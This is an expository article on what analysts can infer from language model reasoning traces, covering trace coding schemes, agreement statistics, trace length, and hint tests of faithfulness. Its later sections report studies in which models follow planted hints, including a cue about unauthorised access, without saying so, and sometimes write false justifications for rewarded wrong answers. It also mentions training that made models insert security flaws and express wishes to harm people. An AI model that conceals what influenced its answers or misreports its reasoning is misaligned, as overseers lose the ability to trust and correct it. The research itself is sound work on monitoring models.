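# Inferring cognition and economic reasoning from language model reasoning traces

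## What a reasoning trace is and what analysts infer from it

Developers now train many large language models to write out intermediate working before they give an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can run from a sentence to many pages, and it reads much like a person talking through a problem. Researchers and auditors read traces to find out how a model arrived at an answer. Some models are agents, which act in steps by calling tools such as a search engine or an ordering system. Analysts read an agent's traces to find out why it bought one thing rather than another, or why it stopped looking when it did. They disagree about how much they can infer from traces, because the same system produces both the behaviour and the apparent account of it.

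### How a model produces a trace

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The drawn token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

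$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Take an agent whose next token will be either "search" or "answer", with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 it continues with "search" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%.

Each sampled token becomes input for the tokens after it, so an early difference between two runs of the same prompt can lead to different arguments and sometimes different answers. A single trace doesn't show how much other runs would vary. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) had four models identify the skills required by a set of fraction problems. In one workflow, the model solved each problem and labelled every step with a skill, and the researchers built a table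 of skills from the labels. In the other, the model wrote the table directly. Across 100 repetitions per condition, the tables built from traces varied more from run to run and agreed somewhat less with an expert's table (a mean overlap of .81 against .88).

This procedure does not separate reasoning from answering. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, for example, generate a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, and software routes the text that follows into a separate stream. In *what is reasoning*, a post on his personal blog, the programmer Armin Ronacher explains that the words in that channel are the same sort of generated text as the answer.

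Training makes the text useful. A model first learns to predict a large body of mostly human writing, which includes worked solutions and people's explanations of their own choices. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many traces for a problem with a checkable answer and training raises the probability of the token sequences that ended in a correct one. This reinforces the sentences in a successful trace equally, whether or not they contributed to the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide to its reasoning models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning tokens help the model plan, use tools and recover from ambiguity. These benefits concern performance, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such training evaluates the answer and that no part of its objective requires the text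 to describe the computation accurately.

A trace can be both useful and accurate. When a model multiplies two long numbers and writes down the partial products, it plausibly uses those steps to get the result. But a trace can also omit something that influenced the answer, even on trivial questions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model's thinking text confirmed the sum, but its answer opened with "No", called the sum incorrect, and then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, and the trace contains no sign of that bias.

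### The trace, its summary, the answer and the later explanation

Most people who believe they have read a model's reasoning have not seen the raw trace, which is the full sequence of tokens the model generated before its answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the downloadable models should pass on the raw trace, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer it. Anthropic tells developers that the visible thinking text from its Claude models is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many of its models return no thinking text by default.

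A summary of a reasoning trace is a second generated text, and its wording and emphasis can differ from the trace's. If the phrase "not worth its cost" appears in a summary, the reader can't tell whether the phrase was in the trace or whether the summarizer used it to condense a long, indecisive passage. Counts of economic words in summaries therefore reflect both the model that produced the trace and the system that summarized it.

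The final answer may also contain reasons, but the model generates those for the user as part of the reply. An explanation the user requests later is even further removed from the original run. Under the gpt-oss conventions, the software keeps earlier reasoning in the model's input during a chain of tool calls and drops it once the model has issued a final message and a new turn begins. If the user then asks "why did you stop searching?", the model no longer has the trace and must construct an explanation from the visible record, much as an outside observer would.

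### Three claims about one sentence

Suppose an agent has to find the price of a replacement pump, and each search carries a small fee. After two searches it writes the following (an invented trace):

> Both suppliers quote about $340. A third might come in a few dollars lower, but another search is not worth its cost. I'll report $340.

It then stops and answers. A reader might draw any of these conclusions:

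- A claim about process: the thought about cost produced the decision to stop.
- A claim about optimisation: the agent compares what one more search would gain with what it would cost, and stops when the gain falls short.
- A claim about development: the agent has learned to make this comparison, and at some earlier point it did not.

These claims are logically separate, though people slide from one to the next without noticing. The process claim can be true while the optimisation claim is false. For example, the sentence might trigger the stop, but the model might generate it after the second search whatever the fee is, as a stock phrase for wrapping up. The reverse is also possible. The fee might change the choice through computation that finished before the first word of the trace, with the sentence about cost as a by-product. A claim about development needs evidence from at least two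 points in time, and the trace covers only one. On a second run of the same prompt, the agent may write "one more search is cheap insurance" and carry on. In the right order, the two samples would look like growth even though the model has not changed.

So these claims need different evidence. To test the process claim, an analyst has to change the sentence, or the internal state behind it, and see whether the decision changes. To test the optimisation claim, the analyst varies the fee and the likely saving and checks whether the stopping point changes accordingly (the exact rule comes later). To test the development claim, the analyst compares saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or at least many samples from an earlier and a later condition.

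Cognitive scientists call an assumption that connects a measurement to a mental process a linking hypothesis. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) describe "process-trace linking", in which researchers treat features of a trace as counterparts of human processing. For example, they might treat a longer trace like a longer response time, as a sign of more effort. The paper calls this approach promising but unsettled, because style and instructions can also affect trace length and it is easy to overstate the causal role of the intermediate text. It also warns more generally that a model can match human behaviour on a task while using a different algorithm, and that a match in one model is at most a proof of possibility. In the pump example, then, stopping at sensible moments doesn't establish that the agent compares costs with benefits.

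### What psychology learned from people's reports

Psychologists debated this kind of evidence half a century ago. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected cases in which people misreported what had influenced them. In the best known, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%, but students explained choosing "Tide" by saying that it was famous or that their mothers used it.

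Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice often answer from a ready-made theory of what would plausibly cause it, not from any memory of their thinking. Their answers are right when the theory happens to be right. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that some subjects may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately.

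Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a theory of when verbal reports are reliable. A person who thinks aloud during a task puts into words what is already in short-term memory, and such reports are good data. Reports are less reliable when the experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as a motive or a general strategy, because the person then has to infer it. On this account, the stocking shoppers failed to identify the cause of their choice because they had never attended to it. The evidence for reports made during the task is strong. In one card-sorting experiment they review, subjects put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Quoting the psychologist Karl Duncker, they add that a report is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

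Later work has moved further from the pessimistic reading. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision and does not bear on introspection of the deciding itself. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at .80 and .86 on average in the two housing studies and at .57 for films, and outside observers who saw all the choices did worse than the choosers. People were less good at reporting the rule by which they had combined the attributes (standardised coefficients of only .22 to .27). Even among humans,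 then, an accurate report of what mattered does not guarantee an accurate report of the calculation, which is what the optimisation claim is about.

### Where the analogy with people breaks

A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because it is produced during the task, while a model's later explanation resembles the reasons shoppers gave afterward for choosing a pair of stockings. But Ericsson and Simon's justification for using think-aloud reports as data does not carry over to traces, because it rests on a theory of human short-term memory and of how speech draws on it. They insisted that a researcher who uses reports as data needs a theory of the instrument, as a physicist needs a theory of the pan balance. Nobody has an equivalent theory of which internal states of a language model are reflected in its words.

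The words also play different roles in human thinking aloud and in a model's trace. A person thinking aloud is mostly adding commentary. Šekrst and Geld cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that undirected thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy. A model's text is input to everything that follows, and writing it out often changes the answer. A trace is therefore more like scratch paper, which can be essential to a calculation without showing why the person chose that calculation.

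Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, says that people's words match their thoughts in most circumstances when they think out loud, that the same is not true of language models, and that nobody should rely on traces even for debugging. The advice about debugging goes too far. Experiments show that models sometimes follow planted hints without mentioning them, but that is a reason to check traces, which people debugging a model can do. Zhang and colleagues more usefully treat a trace as a claim to examine against outside criteria, as researchers in educational testing already do with what a student says while solving a problem.

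Analysts of models have one large advantage over psychologists who study people. Nisbett and Wilson inferred influence by comparing groups of people, and critics objected that group comparisons can't show what any one person had access to. An analyst can run a model a thousand times from the same starting point, with one sentence of the prompt or trace changed, and can inspect the model's internal activity if its weights are open.

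### The dispute over psychological words

Researchers disagree about whether analysts should use psychological words such as "weighs", "decides" and "has learned" for language models. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, defend a version of the practice. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users interact with something like a character in a story, and analysts can predict what the system will do by reasoning about that character's traits.

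The model accounts for some otherwise odd results. When developers train a language model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it also expresses a wish to harm people. This wider change doesn't appear if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. A person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas a person who does it on request is following instructions, and the trained models generalise accordingly. Evidence from inside GPT-4o also fits this explanation, since a feature that controls this kind of generalised misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Results like these give some support for using this vocabulary, but mostly for broad traits such as malice or helpfulness. They give much less support for using it to describe something as specific as a stopping rule that responds to the price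 of a search.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that the field describes models in human terms by default and adopts assumptions along with the vocabulary. They used an automatic measure of whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among abstracts in the main archive of computational linguistics papers, the share with at least one such sentence rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022, and work on interpreting models was among the areas with the highest rates. The increase shows a change in wording but doesn't show that the wording misled anyone. Their better evidence is a set of cases where setting aside the comparison with humans led to a new method. One research group, for example, fed a model's internal state straight back in as its next input, so that the intermediate steps of reasoning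 never became words. They also note that evaluators who treat expressions of hesitation as signs of a model's inner state may be seeing habits produced by training on human-like traits.

Ibrahim and Cheng still accept human comparisons, and they recommend "role-play" as a metaphor for model behaviour, which is close to what Marks and colleagues propose. Both papers also draw on Jacob Andreas's 2022 work on language models as models of agents. The remaining disagreement is about what the psychological words refer to. Marks and colleagues apply them to the Assistant and warn against applying them to the underlying network. They say it is unclear whether a network treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as a computation that helps to produce the Assistant's behaviour. When a novelist writes "he decided the journey was not worth the fare", the sentence describes the character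 and may well help predict what he does in the next chapter, but it doesn't explain why the novelist ended the scene there.

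## Classifying what a trace says

An analyst with ten thousand traces can't read them all, so the usual first step is to sort the text into categories and count how often each appears. Researchers in education and psychology have long coded transcripts of people thinking aloud this way, and the method needs few changes for model traces. Analysts can then use the counts to compare two models, or correct answers with incorrect ones, but they may also draw conclusions about how a model works that counts alone can't support.

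### From text to labels

The analyst first divides each trace into units. Sentences are convenient because each one gets a single label and the labels form a sequence. Longer passages capture behaviour that runs over several sentences, and whole traces are enough if the question is only whether a behaviour occurs.

Researchers next write a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples. Two teams with differently worded codebooks could report very different amounts of economic reasoning in the same traces. In the pump trace, for example, the agent wrote that a third supplier might be a few dollars cheaper but that another search was not worth its cost. That sentence would count under the category "mentions a cost and a benefit", but not if the category required an amount for each, because the agent gave no figure for the search fee.

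People then label a sample by hand, and a language model usually labels the rest. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan et al., 2025) covers 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The researchers labelled 7,067 of these themselves and tested four language models against those labels. GPT-5 came closest, so they used it for the full set. They gave it the codebook and the labels of the preceding sentences, and required it to justify each label.

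### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of units to which two annotators give the same label, but this share is misleadingly high when a category is rare. Suppose two people mark 100 sentences according to whether each compares a cost with a benefit (invented numbers):

| | B marks yes | B marks no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks yes** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A marks no** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
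| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sentences. But each of them answers "no" 90% of the time, so they would agree on most sentences even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low figure fits the table, in which both people assigned the category of interest to only five of the 15 sentences that at least one of them assigned to it.

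GPT-5 matched the human label on 86% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.83. The two figures are close because chance agreement across the eight categories is only about 20%. The gap is wider for yes-or-no labels. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether each trace showed certain behaviours, and compared its judgements with those of three other models. Agreement averaged 84% to 89%, but kappa averaged only 0.46 to 0.56. Kappa was higher for some important categories, such as expressions of uncertainty (0.71 to 0.79), and a manual check of six main behaviours gave 0.90.

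A high kappa shows that annotators apply the codebook consistently, but it doesn't show whether the labelled text affected the model's answer. Annotators may all agree that a sentence checks an earlier step even if the model would have given the same answer without that sentence.

### Two schemes from the study of human thinking

Li, Fan and colleagues took their codebook from Alan Schoenfeld, who watched hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians solving problems aloud. He divided their work into six kinds of episode: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. A seventh, monitoring one's own progress, was added later. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth, answering, because models commit to a final answer in a set format.

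The scheme clearly separates reasoning models from ordinary ones. Seven open models trained to reason spent 34% to 38% of their tokens on implementing a method, 9% to 14% on exploring and 9% to 12% on verifying. Ordinary models spent 41% to 66% on implementing and less than 3% on exploring. Three commercial reasoning models also appeared to explore very little, but the researchers could label only their final answers, so this result describes only what the companies display. The shares also depend on the task. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B spent 11% of its tokens on verifying in the olympiad problems and 56% in a set of grade-school problems.

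Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted correctness from the share of each episode type in a trace and the transitions between episodes. Answers were more likely to be wrong when exploration made up a larger share of the trace or was followed directly by verification or an answer. They were more likely to be correct when exploration was followed by monitoring or fresh analysis. But the regression did not include problem difficulty, and a model plausibly explores more on problems it would get wrong anyway. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which uses a similar scheme, reports that hypothesis generation becomes more common as problems get harder and traces get longer.

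*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader scheme of 28 elements. Some are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence, and others are ways of supervising one's own thinking, such as self-awareness. The rest are ways of organising knowledge (by cause or by time, for example) and operations such as verification and backtracking. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element's presence in the trace as 0, 1 or 2. Because one passage can show several elements, the scheme captures more than single labels do, but it doesn't simply divide the trace into shares.

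The researchers applied it to 192,212 traces from 18 models and to 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. For a direct comparison, people and models worked on the same 30 everyday problems. Model traces were longer, and longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted each score $s$ for the number of words $w$ in the trace:

$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

The length adjustment leaves the score of a trace of median length (368 words) unchanged and lowers a score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace to 1.71. After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were still more frequent in model traces than in people's. People showed more awareness of themselves and their circumstances. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that the general gap arises partly because people leave well-practised steps unspoken.

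When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually less coherent. Coherence averaged 1.81 in correct human traces and 1.02 in incorrect ones, but in models the difference was only 0.18. A supervisor who looks for incoherent reasoning would therefore miss many model failures. Verification was a better signal in models, averaging 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also used the labels to guide models. They worked out the order in which elements tended to appear in successful traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn that order into instructions, which they put before each problem. Among the strongest third of models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems such as dilemmas and policy cases. The weakest third lost 3.6 points overall. The gain may not reflect better reasoning. For questions with no checkable answer,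 the grader compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions, so guided responses may just have become more like the reference. The study also compared this guidance only with no guidance, so it can't show that this particular order mattered.

### What reasoning training makes more frequent

Since models trained to reason explore and verify far more than ordinary models do, as Li, Fan and colleagues found, it is natural to assume that the added behaviours are the ones that make them more accurate. Nyandwi and colleagues tested this on 15,282 traces from 15 open models, with three to nine billion parameters each, across six benchmarks of text and image problems. Where they could, they paired a "thinking" model, trained to produce long traces, with an ordinary model from the same family. For each of nine behaviours they calculated what they call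 lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

A lift of +20 means answers were correct 20 percentage points more often when the behaviour was present. The table shows four of the nine behaviours. The frequencies are ranges across benchmarks, except those for calibration, which come from a single mathematics benchmark.

| Behaviour | Frequency in thinking models | Frequency in ordinary models | Lift, all text models | Difference on the same question, one thinking model |
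|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66% | 68% | +80 | +31 |

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressions of uncertainty became much more frequent in thinking models. Self-correction includes phrases such as "wait", which some readers take as signs of insight. Thinking models showed little or no increase in the behaviours with the highest lift, which were calibrated confidence, use of appropriate domain knowledge, and recognition of missing information. The same pattern appeared in larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters.

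The lists differ partly because some behaviours are responses to trouble. A model corrects itself only after writing something it then treats as wrong, so self-correction tends to appear in traces that have already run into problems. Among traces that contained at least one error, those with self-correction had a 39-point higher chance of reaching the right answer. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern. For that column, the researchers generated eight traces for each of 250 questions and compared traces of the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Self-correction then had almost as large an advantage as calibrated confidence. This comparison covered only one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that the overall figures understate the value of self-correction.

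Another likely reason is that rewarding correct answers also reinforces habits that didn't contribute to them. This can't be the full explanation, because in one pair of OLMo models, self-correction appeared in 34.5% of thinking traces and 1.0% of ordinary ones before any reinforcement learning, when both models had only learned to imitate examples.

The calibration result needs caution because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether a trace's confidence was justified. A judge that has the correct answer is more likely to call the confidence behind a wrong answer excessive, which may partly explain why 99.6% of text answers with "calibrated" confidence were correct. The researchers note that the label was rare in traces that reached the right answer by poor reasoning, but GPT-4o also decided which reasoning was poor. They also warn that lift is not a causal measure, since a trace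 may look well calibrated because the model was already heading toward the right answer.

### Length and effort

Shah and colleagues describe process-trace linking, which includes treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort, by analogy with human response times.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that problems that took people longer also produced longer traces from two gpt-oss models. This held in all six sets of problems they tested, with correlations from .24 to .91. Features that make arithmetic harder for people, such as carrying a digit or adding a third number, also produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. General wordiness can't easily explain this, but it doesn't establish that models and people share a mechanism, because a sum with three numbers takes more words to write out whatever process produces it.

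Hu and Wang also report that the correlation stayed the same when they changed the models' "reasoning effort" setting. This adds little, since the setting hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces and the statistical tests were inconclusive. An earlier result they cite is more informative. When smaller models learned to imitate a reasoning model's traces, they still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human response times fell from .64 to .34.

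Trace length can also fall as difficulty rises, or be unrelated to it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that three reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less as puzzles got harder still. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. This let them measure difficulty exactly, as the number of steps A* needs. The model's trace length roughly followed difficulty on new mazes of the same type, but the relation disappeared on mazes built by a different method. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases, and sometimes it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

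Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how hard it is. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model that had learned to copy one algorithm. The model also failed on 95% of empty grids, so its behavior is weak evidence about competent models. But the experiment explains how both sets of results can be right. Arithmetic and simple logic are probably common in the training data of the gpt-oss models, so longer traces on those tasks may well indicate harder problems. Before using length to measure effort on a new task, an analyst has to check it on versions of that task whose difficulty is known.

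### Correct answers and valid derivations

Ordinary reasoning traces are hard to check at scale, and most readers assume a model's working is sound if its answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained small models from scratch, using only valid traces and problems of up to 15 operations. For each new trace, the program checked whether every quantity was defined before it was used, each step used the right inputs, the arithmetic was correct, and the trace ended with the quantity to be found.

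On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations, more than the models had seen in training, and to 31.6% with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no faulty sums or undefined terms, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantity at some step. For example, a step should add the number of salivary glands in a manatee, which is 21. A trace that instead adds the number of manatees in a salt marsh, which is also 21, still reaches the right answer, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22, so the exact percentages don't carry over to other tasks.

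The researchers also trained some models on traces that belonged to other problems. Every trace these models wrote was irrelevant to its question, but they still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Models trained to answer without a trace got 88%, so the irrelevant text evidently wasn't helping. Other models learned from traces whose opening sentences were scrambled. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, they solved 75% of 15-operation problems, against 25% for models with no trace. An invalid trace can therefore be useless or very useful, and a validity check can't distinguish the two cases. An invalid trace also doesn't show that the computation inside the model was invalid.

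### Readable traces

Scrambled text can improve accuracy, which suggests that a text's usefulness to a model is different from its clarity to a person. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured both. They trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping dates by having them imitate four kinds of reasoning text: traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterward, and short correct derivations produced by a program. They also had 100 people rate the texts, 25 for each kind.

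Three of the four models did best after training on the original R1 traces. People rated those traces lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, and found them the most tiring to read. They rated the program's derivations between 4.6 and 4.9, yet these were among the least effective for training. So clear text isn't necessarily good training material. The study doesn't show that obscurity helps, because the R1 traces also differed from the others in length and content. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness in the sense used here, because raters judged whether the reasoning agreed with the facts in the question and could not have known what influenced the answer.

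Models also tend to produce tidy text where a person would not. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, took 630 remarks by ten students working through chemistry problems and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and continue from the same points. When a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a complete solution in several steps. Its continuations were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before, and the difference grew when it had more information about the problem. It also overestimated how likely the students were to get the next step right, by 33 to 47 percentage points.

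This was role-play on request, and a trace that a model writes for its own use may be less polished. But it fits the finding by Li, Kargupta and colleagues that model traces remain coherent when the answer is wrong. Confusion disrupts a person's speech, so coherent speech is evidence about their thinking. Coherence is much weaker evidence in a language model's trace, because the model can write fluently about a problem it is getting wrong.

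### From labels to process

A further experiment by Puduppully and colleagues shows that inferring a model's process from a label on its trace requires knowing what traces it was trained on. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, trained their models on traces with no unnecessary steps. The models then calculated only the quantities a question required, which Ye and colleagues took as evidence of planning. An annotator would reasonably label such traces "efficient". When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, only 40% of its own traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training traces had none.

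They then returned to the original model, left the text of each problem alone, and asked about a different quantity. If the model worked out what each question needed, its traces should have stayed as lean. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered ones with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led toward the quantity in the original question. The results support the researchers' conclusion that lean traces alone do not establish planning. The researchers also call leanness in iGSM a property of how the questions are posed, which goes somewhat too far, because more than 90% of the correctly answered problems still had traces with no unnecessary steps after the question changed. The experiment does establish that part of the apparent efficiency was a habit of working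 toward the usual endpoint, which more careful labelling of the original traces could not have revealed.

The same problem arises with the pump agent. Annotators may all correctly agree that its sentence compares a cost with a benefit, but only an intervention can show whether that comparison influenced the decision to stop.

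## Testing whether a trace leaves out what influenced the answer

A reader can't tell from a trace alone what it leaves out, so researchers introduce a known influence. In the hint test, they add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They then check whether the model switches to B and whether the remark appears in the trace as a reason for the answer. The test follows the logic of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, with the cue in place of the stockings' position.

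### The procedure and the correction for chance

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases admit the cue's influence.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, with and without a cue pointing to one option, and the model switches to the cued option on 200 of them. If 68 of those 200 traces mention the cue's influence, the raw acknowledgment rate is 68/200, or 34%.

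Some of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, because answers vary from run to run. The model also switched to one of the two remaining options on 60 questions, or about 30 per option, although no cue recommended them. If chance switches land equally on all options, about 30 of the 200 switches to the cued option were chance too. That leaves 170 for which the cue was responsible, and a corrected rate of 68/170, or 40%. In general,

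$$F = \frac{m}{s - \dfrac{o}{k-2}}$$

where $s$ is the number of switches to the cued option, $m$ is the number of those with an acknowledgment, $o$ is the number of switches to other options, and $k$ is the number of options.

The assumption about chance switches fails when the cue points to the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong often gets it right on a second attempt without the cue, so chance switches concentrate on the cued option. The cue did not cause these switches, so a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out no influence. *CRoS* (2026) limits the problem by using only wrong hints, only questions that the model first answered correctly, and open-ended answers, where a model is unlikely to match the hint by chance.

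Leaving out the third step changes what the rate means. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models acknowledged hints in only 20.7% of trials, but this counts every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. A trace that doesn't mention an ignored hint has omitted nothing that changed the answer. In the main experiment, about 70% of the answers that followed the hint came with an acknowledgment, though that figure includes runs in which the prompt instructed the model to report hints.

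How cases are selected can guarantee a perfect score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes software that removes a hint from the prompt if the model's explanation doesn't credit it, so that the model answers without it. If the software correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint, every answer that still follows a hint also credits it, so the score is 100%. Users may well want this protection, but it doesn't make the model more likely to credit the hints that influence it.

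### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern, and found that these features changed models' answers but were rarely mentioned in the written reasoning. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a causal chain in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone shapes the answer.

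In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The cues ranged from neutral ones, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer, to more troubling ones, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and now knew the answer. On average, Claude acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling cues, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

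Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems made models acknowledge hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

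Anthropic concluded that reasoning models often "hide" their true thought processes. The experiment shows that traces omit an influence, but it doesn't show that the model intends to conceal it, as "hide" implies.

### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered each question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for each question. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times in response to the five cues that consisted of added text.

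Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. These are raw rates, so chance switches have probably lowered them slightly.

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a different version of the model. Young's cues were more explicit. For example, the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, whereas Anthropic's left the decision to the model. The judging also differed, so the gap is not evidence that R1 became more likely to disclose what influenced its answers.

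The studies also disagree about which influences models admit most readily. In Young's results, models acknowledged the cue about unauthorised access most often (79.4%) and a professor's opinion much less often (53.9%). Young suggests that safety training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking openly, while deference to authority is harder for them to admit. But *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports the opposite order, with models acknowledging leaked answers 1% to 3% of the time and hints that appeal to a wish to please 17% to 47% of the time. In Anthropic's study, Claude acknowledged the troubling cues more often than its own average, while R1 acknowledged them less often than its own. A rate measured for one kind of cue is therefore weak evidence of the rate for another.

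### What the answer leaves out

Young also compared traces with final answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), using 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor who read only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgments. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

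Most of the omissions in the models with the largest gaps have an innocent explanation in the answer format. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and the model often answered with only a letter, which left no room to acknowledge the hint. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found some that were worse. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's trace noted a fact that supported an option other than the hinted one, but its answer gave the hinted option and defended it with a physiological mechanism that the trace never mentioned.

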